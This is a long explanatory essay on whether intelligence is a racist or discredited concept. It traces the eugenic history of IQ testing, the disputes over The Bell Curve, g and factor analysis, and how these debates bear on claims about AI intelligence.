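# Is intelligence a racist or discredited concept? The argument and its use in debates about AI

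## What do people mean when they call intelligence a contested or racist concept?

Intelligence, in everyday speech, is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since the early twentieth century, and computer scientists have used the same word since the 1950s for what they hope to build in machines. Some critics argue that the concept developed as a way to rank people by race and class, that it has no sound scientific meaning, and that calling a machine intelligent repeats both faults. Defenders answer that an idea's history does not determine whether it is sound, that mental tests measure something real, or that researchers can measure what AI systems do, whatever they call it. In popular media, *Weaponizing IQ* (2026), an NPR podcast episode on intelligence testing and eugenics, asked whether people should still rank human intelligence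 at all now that AI companies talk of "super intelligence".

When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) described it as "our most intelligent model". OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman similarly told reporters that GPT-5.5 was "a new class of intelligence", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender writes that attempts to define AI fail because they rely on the idea of human intelligence, which she considers "an ill-defined concept, based on race science". (Race science is the attempt to prove by measurement that some races are innately superior to others.) She was not answering Google or OpenAI in particular, but her objection is typical of how critics respond to such announcements.

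### Four claims

Bender's remark contains two complaints, one about definition and one about origins. The wider critique can be separated into four claims. The historical claim is that people developed the concept of intelligence to justify a social hierarchy. The scientific claim is that intelligence tests do not measure any one real property. The political claim is that using the concept does harm now, whatever it did a century ago. The application claim is that the concept does not carry over to machines, whatever its merits for people. Bender and Hanna make all four claims within a few paragraphs of *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, an excerpt from their book *The AI Con*.

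When writers treat these claims as one, evidence for one seems to support the others. A psychologist's letters from 1916 may show what he wanted from his test, but they cannot settle whether the test works, let alone whether a language model is intelligent. Defenders of the concept make the same mistake when they treat proof that IQ predicts school grades as evidence that the concept does no political harm.

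These claims are separable, since some people hold some of them and not others. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, traces a line from Aristotle, who thought that people lacking in reason were slaves by nature, to the American psychologists who used mental tests to argue for white superiority. He argues that this legacy still distorts debates about AI. He therefore holds the historical and political claims, but he expressly takes no side on the scientific one, and says that the ideological use of the concept "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise" (psychometrics is the measurement of mental traits).

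In *IQ, and Mental Testing More Generally* (2011), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls intelligence research a dead end "of almost no scientific value" because he thinks its methods are faulty. He also finds the uses of IQ obnoxious, but his scientific objection does not depend on that, because he sees the same methodological flaws in many other parts of psychology and social science. If he is right, intelligence research would be unsound even if its history were blameless.

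A person can also accept the science of IQ and fear its politics. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2017), describes himself as an "IQ realist" and defends the tests without reservation, even against the common charge of cultural bias. Yet he finds his fellow realists "a scary bunch" and reports hearing some of them advocate forced sterilization for people with low IQs. This is one man's impression of his acquaintances, and it concerns the concept's defenders more than the concept. Other political objections don't depend on IQ at all. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that promises of human-level AI help companies win public money and escape regulation.

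The application claim has independent supporters, who differ in how much they assert. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, accept research on human intelligence and work within it. They define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a *novel* goal. They conclude that AI systems trained on the kind of problem they later face have displayed achievement or expertise rather than intelligence, much like a student who has practised on past papers. This conclusion is empirical and concerns the systems of early 2024, so later results on unfamiliar problems could overturn it. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, go further. They argue that even flawless performance of a task that people associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. No test result could refute this claim, but its supporters still need to explain what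 *would* make a system intelligent.

### IQ, g and the language of testing

An IQ is a test score that places a person relative to a human reference population. The test designers convert raw scores so that the average comes out at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − population mean) / population standard deviation

Someone one standard deviation above the mean has an IQ of 115, and on the usual bell-shaped distribution about 84 per cent of the population score lower. The score shows where a person ranks relative to others, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang has warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than humans. He cannot be using the IQ scale, because the phrase has no meaning on it.

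*g* stands for "general factor". If a few hundred people take a vocabulary test, a number puzzle and a test of rotating shapes in the mind, those who do well on one tend to do better than average on the others. *g* is the statistical dimension that summarises these positive correlations, but the correlations alone don't show what produces them. The British psychologist Charles Spearman, who introduced *g*, thought of it as a sort of mental energy, while the American L. L. Thurstone preferred a model with seven primary abilities, as a blogger recounts in *The General Intelligence of Robots*.

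Psychologists call intelligence a *construct*, meaning a property that they infer from test results or behaviour rather than observe directly. Calling it a construct does not discredit it. Gignac and Szodorai also count anxiety, self-esteem, energy in physics and fitness in biology as constructs. Because a construct can't be observed directly, a test of one needs both reliability and construct validity. *Reliability* is the consistency of the scores, so the same person should get roughly the same result on another occasion. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the test measures the property it claims to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. Nineteenth-century scientists who used skull size as a proxy for mental ability could have got the same figure each time they measured a skull, but they still would have learned nothing about its owner's mind. The scientific claim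 in the critique is mainly about validity, so replying that IQ scores are stable does not answer it.

Critics who call intelligence "ill-defined" have a point about the definitions. Gignac and Szodorai recall a 1986 survey in which two dozen experts gave two dozen answers. They note that definitions have converged since then, and cite one signed by 52 professors (the ability to "reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly" and so on), but they find it unsatisfactory because it lists examples of intelligence without stating what unites them. A reviewer of *The AI Con* objects, in *"The AI Con" Con*, that a word can be hard to define and still apply to real things, as "explosion" does. This reply works for everyday remarks that a person or a program is clever. It is much weaker for test scores, because somebody has to decide which tasks go into the test and which answers count, and Gignac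 and Szodorai themselves insist on clear and specific definitions for measurement.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is even less well defined. It roughly means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at about human level, but there is no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender quote, describes autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They also cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. A program could meet one of these definitions and not the other. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues classify the competing definitions and argue that each contains choices about what is worth valuing, which its proponents present as merely technical. OpenAI's definition, for example, leaves out the things people do without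 being paid.

### Two meanings of "general"

Psychologists and AI researchers mean different things by "general" in *general intelligence*, and much of the dispute depends on the difference. In psychology, it refers to the variance among people that different tests share, so *g* describes how people differ. In AI, it refers to how many kinds of task a single system can do.

Generality in the AI researcher's sense and *g* do not imply each other. If everybody in a population could read, cook, calculate and navigate, but skill at one of these tasks did not predict skill at another, each person would be general in this sense, but there would be no *g*. If fifty programs could only play chess, draughts and Go, and those better at one game were always better at the other two, a statistician would find a strong general factor in their scores, although every program would be narrow.

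Bender distinguishes several ways AI researchers use the related word "generalization." A system generalizes in a modest sense if it works on data that its developers held back during training. An algorithm is general-purpose if engineers can train it on photographs for one job and on text for another, even though each resulting system is specialized. Bender thinks the harm comes from a third sense, the ambition to build a learner as flexible as a human being. Only this third sense is close to what people mean by AGI.

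Psychologists and AI researchers mean different things by "intelligence", and the two meanings are easy to confuse. The reviewer in *"The AI Con" Con* complains that Bender and Hanna ignore IQ's success in predicting important life outcomes. He then defines general intelligence as the ability to reason well across a number of domains, and concludes that "AI already has some degree of general intelligence". The evidence about IQ concerns differences among people, but his definition concerns breadth of ability, which he then attributes to machines. His conclusion may well be true, but the correlation between IQ and people's life outcomes doesn't support it.

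The distinction between breadth of tasks and *g* is also a problem for the critics. If the two are different, flaws in *g*, or in the people who promoted it, do not automatically undermine the claim that a program can do many kinds of work. A critic needs some further link, such as evidence that AI researchers took their idea of intelligence from the IQ tradition. Gignac and Szodorai deliberately make such a link by proposing to understand AGI as the variance that artificial systems' performances share, which brings the psychological meaning into computing. Their proposal is unusual, though, and most definitions in circulation are about breadth.

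### The charge of denial

Some defenders of intelligence research think its critics aren't really arguing about evidence. This charge has no standard name, but Tezuka (2021), writing under a pseudonym in *Cognitive Creationism Compared to Young-Earth Creationism*, calls the rejection of intelligence research a form of "science denialism" and borrows the phrase "cognitive creationism" from the science writer Michael Shermer. Tezuka applies the phrase to people who reject well-established findings, such as the genetic contribution to IQ differences between individuals, and to people who reject a hypothesis on moral grounds before looking at the data.

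These are rather different accusations. Tezuka accepts that there is no consensus on why average scores differ between some ethnic groups, and exempts scholars such as James Flynn and Jelte Wicherts, who attribute the gaps to environment. But if the causes are unsettled, someone who refuses on principle to consider a genetic explanation may be closed-minded without denying any established fact, so the word "denialism" suits the first group much better than the second.

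Experiments give some support to the suspicion behind the label. For *Morally offensive scientific findings* (2026), psychologists ran five experiments in which 7,040 participants read scientific abstracts that were identical except for how morally welcome the conclusion was. Participants offended by the conclusion were more likely to call the writing incomprehensible, deny that the question was empirical, and endorse complaints about the study that contradicted each other. So people can express moral offence as methodological criticism, at least when reading abstracts. The experiments did not concern AI, and they don't show whether any particular criticism of IQ is mistaken, since an offended reader may still be right about a flaw. Some defenders of the concept offer an explanation other than denial. In *An endless cycle of ignorance is the consequence of not offering classes*, an editorial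 in the journal *Intelligence*, Matzel (2024) blames university psychology departments for not teaching the subject.

"AI denialism" is a separate accusation. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, uses it for journalists and academics who maintain that AI is incompetent, that it merely matches patterns, or that it will matter little to the economy. These claims don't concern race or the history of testing. The AI executive Louis Rosenberg uses the term for people who he thinks cannot face the loss of human cognitive supremacy. Richard Stevens, in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, replies that denialism means rejecting established facts, that most critics of AI don't do this, and that Rosenberg treats disagreement as a psychological problem. Stevens also points out that Rosenberg names no denialists.

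Bender makes a different objection in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026). She writes that opponents of AI understand the companies' premises and refuse to accept them, not because they are frightened or under-informed but because they would rather talk about the harm done in producing and using the systems. This is a good answer to anyone who calls her ignorant, but a weaker one to Mounk, whose complaint is partly about what the systems can do. Bender says that devising demanding tests for AI companies is not her job. That may be true, but a critic who declines to test the systems' abilities has to rely on other people's results when arguing about them.

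## How did intelligence testing become tied to racism and eugenics?

The link between intelligence and eugenics is older than intelligence tests. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), published more than thirty years before anyone had a working intelligence test, the English scientist Francis Galton set out to show that people inherit mental ability and that it determines how far they get in life. In 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" for the programme of improving a population by controlling who has children. As Cave recounts, Galton wanted to give "the more suitable races or strains of blood" an advantage. He also thought that the poor were poor because they were less intelligent, and that society should discourage them from having children.

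Cave adds that English speakers rarely used the word "intelligence" until the late nineteenth century, and argues that it became common as part of eugenicist and colonial thinking. This supports the critique's historical claim, though it is evidence about the word rather than the idea. Cave's history of the idea begins with Plato, more than two thousand years before Galton. Plato's ideal ruler was a philosopher with a good memory and a gift for learning. Galton and his followers gave this old idea a new name and a scientific programme.

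### Binet's test in America

The French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first test that resembled a modern one in Paris in 1905, to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. According to the encyclopedia article *IQ and Testing*, Binet compared what a child could do with what children of various ages typically could do. A ten-year-old who could do only what most seven-year-olds can had a "mental age" of seven. Binet recommended remedial teaching for such children, including courses of what he called "mental orthopedics", which suggests that he did not think a low score was permanent.

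American psychologists used the test differently. Henry Goddard, a eugenicist, translated it into English in 1908 and distributed about 22,000 copies. Lewis Terman of Stanford University published a longer version, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916 and popularised the IQ. At that time testers calculated an IQ by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplying by 100. Terman treated the result as a measure of innate ability. He also predicted that experiments would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence", and he worried about the birth rate among people he considered inferior.

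Binet's role counts against the claim that racists invented intelligence testing. It does not help defenders of testing much, though, because Terman's version was the one that spread through American psychology, and psychologists still use an updated form of it.

### The Army tests and Brigham's ranking

After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the psychologist Robert Yerkes ran a programme that tested about 1.75 million Army recruits. Yerkes wrote that the tests would help the Army remove men with mental defects, balance the strength of its units, classify recruits and pick out exceptional men. Recruits who could read English took the Alpha examination, which had eight parts, including arithmetic, analogies and general information. The rest took the Beta examination, which had seven puzzles with pictures and designs that the examiners explained in mime.

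Neither examination measured well. Six of Alpha's eight parts were so hard that the most common score was zero, while Beta was too easy. *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924* (Snyderman and Herrnstein, 1983) reports these flaws and adds that the tests arrived too late in the war to affect how the Army used its men. The tests did show that psychologists could examine hundreds of people at once. Within thirty months of the first group test's publication, schools had tested some four million children, according to Cronbach (1975).

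Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the Army programme, used its results to rank races in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). He drew on the scores of about 81,000 native-born Americans, 12,000 immigrants and 23,000 Black recruits. He divided Europeans into three supposed races, which he called Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean. He ranked Nordics highest and Black Americans lowest, with the Alpine and Mediterranean groups in between but closer to the bottom.

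The Army had recorded each immigrant's country of birth, so to rank Europeans by race, Brigham had to estimate what share of each country's population had Nordic, Alpine or Mediterranean "blood". His treatment of race relied partly on *The Passing of the Great Race* by Madison Grant, who believed in Nordic superiority. Brigham admitted that he had made the estimates as a novice in anthropology, and he apologised for them.

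Brigham also had to explain why immigrants who had lived in America for more than twenty years scored about as well as the native-born, while recent arrivals scored worse. He concluded that each wave of immigrants had been less intelligent than the last. He rejected the obvious explanation, that people do better on American tests as they learn the language and get used to the country, because scores rose just as much on Beta, which required no English. But time in America could have helped people with Beta too, since a recruit who had been to an American school was used to solving puzzles on paper against the clock.

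Brigham even objected to comparing groups with the same education. He argued that matching Black and white children by schooling meant choosing either superior Black children or inferior white ones. This assumes the difference he was trying to prove, and anyone who accepted his argument could never find out whether schooling explained the gap.

From this evidence he predicted that American intelligence would decline. He wanted immigration to be "highly selective", but thought it more important to prevent "the continued propagation of defective strains" among people already in the country. The Center for Genetics and Society places him in a national movement that sought to restrict immigration and sterilize people it considered undesirable. Four years after the book appeared, the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell*, a case about a young woman whom the state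 had classed as feeble-minded.

Brigham had critics from the start. E. G. Boring, who had analysed the Army data and read much of Brigham's manuscript, wrote in 1923 that Brigham was probably wrong. The social psychologist Kimball Young said that anthropologists had long ago abandoned the idea of a superior Nordic race. William Bagley found that recruits from states with better schools got higher Alpha scores, although this correlation alone could not show which caused which. The journalist Walter Lippmann called intelligence testing an "engine of cruelty", as Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War* recounts. In June 1924 the Black scholar Horace Mann Bond attacked the tests in *The Crisis* for ignoring the environments people grew up in. Facing History & Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions* (2020) reprints part of his article, in which he calls it unfair to compare the children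 of professional families in a wealthy part of New York with people from very different social classes.

Brigham retracted his conclusions in 1930, but the United States had already passed a new immigration law six years earlier. An EBSCO reference article links his retraction to the attacks on his methods, and Cave writes that he admitted his whole analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless. The retraction is unusually strong evidence against the ranking because Brigham made the ranking himself. It also shows that a psychologist could reject the racial comparisons on scientific grounds without waiting for the politics to change.

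### Did the tests shape the 1924 immigration law?

The Immigration Act of 1924 based each country's quota on how many of its emigrants had been living in the United States in 1890. The previous law had used the 1910 census. Most immigrants from southern and eastern Europe had arrived after 1890, so the change shut out many people from those regions, including Jews who might otherwise have escaped the Nazis.

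Critics of testing often blame the psychologists for this. In *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests*, Gould (1981), an extract from his book *The Mismeasure of Man*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould writes that congressional debates "frequently invoked the army data". He thinks that Congress might never even have considered the harsh national quotas without those data and eugenicist propaganda. (His wider attack on IQ belongs to the argument about whether the science is sound.)

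Snyderman and Herrnstein checked this claim against the congressional record and found very little to support it. None of the Act's 32 sections mentions intelligence or tests. In more than 600 pages of floor debate, they found a single exchange about the Army results. A congressman from Tennessee cited them against immigrants, and a congressman from New York answered that states with more foreign-born residents did not have more mentally deficient recruits. None of the leading testers gave evidence to Congress.

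The tests came up a little more often in committee. Harry Laughlin, a eugenicist who favoured restriction, submitted a 206-page report on immigration that included six pages on intelligence. Francis Kinnicutt of the Immigration Restriction League recommended Brigham's book to a Senate committee as the most important ever written on the subject. The committee's chairman, LeBaron Colt, thanked him but said that senators could not take the Army tests "as a real test", and pointed out that Mediterranean peoples had built Athens and Rome.

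Snyderman and Herrnstein were not neutral, and Herrnstein later co-wrote *The Bell Curve*. They admit that they did not search the committee hearings exhaustively, and a congressman could have read Brigham and been influenced by him without ever citing him. But one exchange in 600 pages is hard to reconcile with Gould's word "frequently".

They are less convincing when they argue that testers in general did not think their results favoured a restrictive law. Many of Brigham's reviewers were sceptical, but Terman warned in 1922 that unrestricted immigration could damage the nation's "germ plasm", and Yerkes, in his foreword to Brigham's book, praised it as a service to law-makers. Prominent testers therefore offered Congress a racist argument, though it already had many others. The House committee's majority report called for "racial homogeneity" without mentioning tests, and Congress would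 probably have passed the law without the testers' argument.

The article also corrects a famous story about Ellis Island, the immigration station in New York. Writers often report that Goddard found 83 per cent of Jewish immigrants, 80 per cent of Hungarians, 79 per cent of Italians and 87 per cent of Russians to be "feeble-minded". His study covered only 178 steerage passengers, and he left out those who seemed obviously normal or obviously feeble-minded. He said he was not estimating the rate among immigrants in general, and he thought a poor environment was more likely than heredity to be the cause. He was still careless, because he wrote that the figures would need only a relatively small reduction to apply to steerage passengers as a whole, even though his test exaggerated feeble-mindedness among native-born adults too.

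### *The Bell Curve* and "Mainstream Science on Intelligence"

Eugenics lost its respectability in Britain and America after Nazi Germany showed where it could lead, but the argument about race and testing kept coming back. Cronbach reports that by 1975 the California Legislature had voted twice to prohibit group mental testing in schools.

The biggest public dispute followed in 1994, when Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*. They argued that intelligence increasingly determines which social class Americans end up in, and that genes may explain part of the difference in average IQ between racial groups. In the last part of the book they proposed, among other policies, ending welfare programmes that they believed subsidised births among poor women, who they said were disproportionately likely to have low IQs. They did not propose sterilization,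 but readers who knew the history could recognise the eugenicists' worry about who was having children.

Many reviewers dismissed the book's idea of intelligence as outdated pseudoscience. Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist at the University of Delaware, thought they were misleading the public about her field and offered the *Wall Street Journal* an essay. The editor, David Brooks, turned it down but said he would consider a short statement with 10 to 15 expert signatures, delivered within two weeks. She drafted the text, asked half a dozen leading researchers to check it, and faxed it to possible signers. The signers could not revise it, and she did not tell them who else had signed. The statement, *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, appeared on 13 December 1994, and the journal *Intelligence* later reprinted it with her account of how she had written it (Gottfredson, 1994).

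The first of the statement's 25 points is the definition of intelligence that Gignac and Szodorai found unsatisfactory. It describes "a very general mental capability" that involves abilities such as reasoning, planning, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. It adds that intelligence is "not merely book learning, a narrow academic skill, or test-taking smarts". Microsoft researchers later used this definition in a paper on GPT-4, which is one reason critics of AI still discuss the statement.

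The statement also puts the average IQ at about 100 for white Americans and about 85 for Black Americans, with Hispanic groups roughly midway between and Jews and East Asians somewhat above 100. It says that the groups overlap considerably and that people from every group score at every level. It puts the heritability of IQ, the share of the differences among individuals that is associated with genetic differences, at between 0.4 and 0.8. It adds that the causes of differences *within* a group need not be the causes of differences *between* groups. It says that there is no definitive answer to why the group averages differ, that most experts think environment matters, and that "genetics could be involved too". It concludes that the findings neither dictate nor preclude any policy.

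The statement's fifth point is that the tests are not culturally biased against Black Americans or any other native-born English speakers, because IQ scores predict equally accurately for all of them. Snyderman and Rothman's *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*, an earlier poll of specialists, found that respondents considered the tests somewhat biased by race and social class. They still valued the tests, and most thought the gap between Black and white averages was partly genetic, a view that the scientific consensus now rejects. The survey suggests that, except on bias, the statement was closer to the expert opinion of its time than its harshest critics allowed.

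Gottfredson invited 131 academics to sign, with these results:

| Response | Number |
|---|---|
| Signed | 52 |
| Declined because the statement did not represent the mainstream | 7 |
| Declined because they did not know whether it did | 11 |
| Declined for other reasons | 30 |
| No answer by the deadline | 31 |

Her own table lists the last 31 as "not located before deadline", though critics sometimes say they ignored her. The whole exercise took about two weeks, so we can infer little from their silence. It is fairer to compare the 52 who signed with the 48 who refused, which is a narrow margin for a document presented as mainstream.

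She says that refusing to sign did not necessarily mean disagreeing. Apart from the 11 who felt they did not know enough, she counted 27 people who gave a reason. Of these, 11 disagreed with the content, including four who rejected the idea of general intelligence altogether. Six objected to how she had presented the material, for example because it left out too many complications. Four feared for their jobs or funding, four did not want to be associated with the statement or its likely signers, and two did not want to sign "at this time".

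Gottfredson concludes that political pressure keeps scholars quiet, and says that over a third of those who declined gave reasons that point to it. In her table, the last three groups total ten people, which is over a third of the 27 who gave a reason but only about a fifth of the 48 who declined. She alone classified the replies, and she had a stake in the result. Still, those ten people declined for reasons other than disagreement, so not all 48 refusals were votes against.

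Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association, had refused to sign the statement. In an article published after his death in 1996, he judged that only ten of the 52 signers were experts in measurement. This matters more for the points about how well the tests work than for those about heredity, since the signers included well-known behaviour geneticists such as Robert Plomin. Campbell also objected that the claim about bias did not account for unequal educational opportunity, and that the order of the points inclined readers towards a genetic explanation of the racial gap.

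The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, reported that at least 20 signers had received money from the Pioneer Fund, a foundation with a long history of promoting eugenics. Gottfredson was one of them. The signers also included one of the Fund's directors, R. Travis Osborne, and two of its future presidents, J. Philippe Rushton and Richard Lynn. The money does not make any of the 25 points false, but it weakens the claim that the list represented a neutral scientific centre. It also shows that the connection between intelligence research and organised eugenics outlasted Brigham's generation.

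The American Psychological Association took longer to respond to the controversy. Its 11-member task force, led by the psychologist Ulric Neisser, worked for six months. The Association released the task force's report, *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1995), in August 1995 and published it in its journal in February 1996. Three members of the task force had also signed Gottfredson's statement.

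Gottfredson says the report reinforces her claim to represent the mainstream because it too concludes that differences in intelligence exist, can be measured fairly, are partly genetic within races, and affect people's lives. The two documents largely agree on these points, but they differ over what might explain the gap between Black and white averages. The task force found no support for a genetic explanation and said that nobody knew the cause. The statement, published in the *Wall Street Journal*, also said the cause was unknown, but it said genes might be involved without mentioning that there was no direct evidence for this.

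## Does measured intelligence hold up as a scientific construct?

The 1994 statement and the task force's report agree on so much partly because both start from the positive correlations among mental tests, which most critics of testing also accept. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, reports that it appears in many populations and with very different tasks. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Shalizi rejects *g* but concedes that almost any set of mental tests will correlate positively, especially if nobody has trained for them. Critics and defenders of *g* disagree about what causes the correlations.

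### The one-factor model

In 1904 Spearman proposed that a single factor causes them. In his model every test score has two parts:

test score = loading × *g* + specific part

The test score and *g* are both scaled here to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The *loading* is the correlation between the test and *g*. The specific part covers the skills that only this test requires, along with luck on the day, and is uncorrelated with *g* and with the specific part of any other test.

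Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 on *g* and a number puzzle has a loading of 0.7. The two tests have only *g* in common, so the model predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between them. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance in scores that *g* accounts for, which is 64 per cent for the vocabulary test and 49 per cent for the puzzle.

This model can be tested. If *g* is the only thing the tests share, vocabulary scores should not predict puzzle scores among people with the same *g*. That was nearly true of Spearman's own data, but Shalizi recounts how larger and more varied sets of tests refuted the model. Two verbal tests, for example, usually correlate more strongly than their loadings on *g* predict. Psychologists responded by adding narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, and many now put *g* at the top of a hierarchy, as whatever the narrower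 abilities have in common.

*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* says that *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in intelligence tests. An intelligence researcher writing in The Psychologist puts the share at 40 to 50 per cent, and Shalizi puts it at around a third. Even on the highest of these estimates, 40 per cent of the variance comes from something else.

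### Gould's charge of reification

In *The Mismeasure of Man*, Gould accused psychologists of *reification*, treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. Jacobin's *Remeasuring Stephen Jay Gould* (2017) describes the fallacy as the belief that intelligence reduces to a single number that we can use to rank people. This combines two separate objections, one to treating intelligence as a thing and the other to ranking people by it. A school can rank its pupils by their average mark without supposing that the average causes the marks. Likewise, ranking people by IQ may be unwise or unfair, but it does not require believing that *g* is a thing in the head.

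Gould's technical argument was that the mathematics could not show that *g* was real, because psychologists can describe the same correlations with different factors. We can picture each test as an arrow, with correlated tests pointing in similar directions. Spearman ran an axis through the middle of the bundle and called it *g*. Thurstone turned the axes until each one passed close to a cluster of similar arrows, such as the verbal tests. The two sets of axes describe the correlations equally well, but *g* appears only in Spearman's.

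Defenders of *g* answer that Thurstone's abilities correlate with one another, so a second factor analysis, run on the abilities, brings *g* back. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) likewise describes a hierarchy of factors as a way to reconcile Spearman's view with Thurstone's. This is a good reply to the claim that a different choice of axes gets rid of *g*, but it shows only that the abilities share variance, as the tests do. Gould could have accepted this and still asked what causes the shared variance.

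Gould's book won awards and pleased general readers, but *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* reports that scholars received it much less favorably. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of *g*, complained that Gould had misrepresented him and had put together "a museum collection of scientific fossils". Jensen was right about the fossils, since the faults of nineteenth-century skull measurement tell us little about a modern test. But Gould's argument about factor analysis does not depend on those faults.

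### The dispute over Morton's skulls

The most famous of these old studies is by Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician who collected nearly a thousand human skulls and compared the average volume of the braincase in different races. For the results he published in 1839, Morton filled the skulls with seed. He later switched to lead shot, which gave more consistent measurements. Gould noticed that the switch had raised the African average by 5.4 cubic inches, the Native American average by 2.2 and the Caucasian average by only 1.8. Gould suspected that Morton had unconsciously crammed more seed into the skulls of white people, since seed can be packed loosely or tightly.

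Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls whose volumes Morton had published. Only seven of Morton's figures differed significantly from theirs, and his mistakes did not favour white people. The researchers also found errors in Gould's work, including his claim that Morton's average skull volume for Native Americans "plummeted" between 1839 and 1849. It fell by 0.3 cubic inches.

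Weisberg and Paul (2016) pointed out in *Morton, Gould, and Bias* that Gould had always accepted the shot measurements and that his argument relied on them. Confirming that Morton measured accurately with shot cannot show whether he had packed the seed fairly years before. Their logic was right, but Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, then reported finding seed measurements for at least 51 skulls, handwritten by Morton in his own copy of his catalogue. For skulls measured both ways, the average rise from seed to shot was 1.9 cubic inches for Africans and 3.4 for Caucasians, the reverse of what Gould expected. The African figure comes from only five skulls, so it is weak evidence by itself. But Mitchell also has a better explanation for Gould's discrepancy. Morton had borrowed many of the skulls for the 1839 study and never remeasured them, so Gould was comparing averages from different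 sets of skulls.

Gould was therefore probably wrong about Morton's seed measurements. Mitchell still considers Morton's science biased, because the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann obtained very similar measurements and used them to argue for equality and the abolition of slavery, while Morton used his to support a racial hierarchy. Critics of IQ can fairly cite this as a case where prejudice shaped how a scientist interpreted sound measurements. The case has no bearing on whether *g* exists, since Morton never tested anyone's abilities.

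### A general factor without a general ability

During the First World War, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson devised a rival to Spearman's theory that shows clearly how *g* could appear without a general ability. In a simple example, the mind contains 1,000 separate abilities. They all vary equally from person to person, and strength in one doesn't predict strength in any other. Each test draws on 500 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those abilities.

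Any two tests share about 250 abilities, because the second draws on about half of the 500 that the first uses. The shared abilities make up half of each score, so the correlation between the two tests is about 250/500 = 0.5. For ten such tests, each with a variance of 1, the first principal component (the single dimension that captures as much of their total variance as possible) has a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, out of a total of 10. One dimension therefore accounts for 55 per cent of the variance, about as much as *g* does in real tests, although no general ability is present.

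Spearman's model would also fit these invented scores perfectly. If every test had a loading of about 0.71 on *g*, each pair would correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5 again. The correlations alone couldn't show which model had produced them. In *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* (2014), the philosopher Kent Johnson treats factor analysis as an example of underdetermination, where the evidence fits more than one theory.

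Shalizi simulated a less tidy version of Thomson's model, with 11 tests, 1,000 imaginary people and 2,766 independent abilities. The tests drew on different numbers of abilities, and only three abilities were used in all of them. A single factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance, and the scores passed a standard statistical check for having just one factor. Shalizi notes that this run was unusually high, and the average over a thousand repeats was 29 per cent. He also points out that any set of positively correlated measurements must mathematically produce a general factor, whatever they measure. When he analyses ten attributes of cars, the leading factor is roughly the car's size.

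Shalizi also complains that psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones, so the evidence for *g* is circular. Defenders can reply that different test-makers keep finding the same factor. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues compared three test batteries taken by the same adults and found that the *g* factors from the three batteries correlated almost perfectly. This is good evidence that *g* does not depend on who writes the test. It does not count against Thomson, however, because in his model any large battery draws on the same pool of abilities and would give the same factor.

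Jensen and another leading psychologist, Hans Eysenck, raised better objections. If a test's loading depends on how many abilities it uses, narrow tests should have low loadings, but some have high ones. Repeating digits forwards and backwards look like almost the same task, yet scores on the two correlate only modestly, while some apparently unrelated tests correlate highly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one skill and spares the others, whereas Thomson's model predicts a more general impairment. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, are not sure that the facts behind these objections are robust. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, report that a modern version of Thomson's model can compete on equal terms with Spearman's on the existing data.

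Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson reintroduced general intelligence under another name. If each of the small abilities can contribute to any test, he says, then each is already a piece of general ability, and the whole pool is *g* divided into parts. He also objects that Thomson never explained how a mind would coordinate thousands of these pieces to solve a problem that takes several steps. Tredoux is right that a person's total across the pool would behave exactly as *g* does. But in Thomson's model that total is only a sum, and nothing in the person raises all the abilities together. Thomson and Spearman disagreed about whether such a common cause exists.

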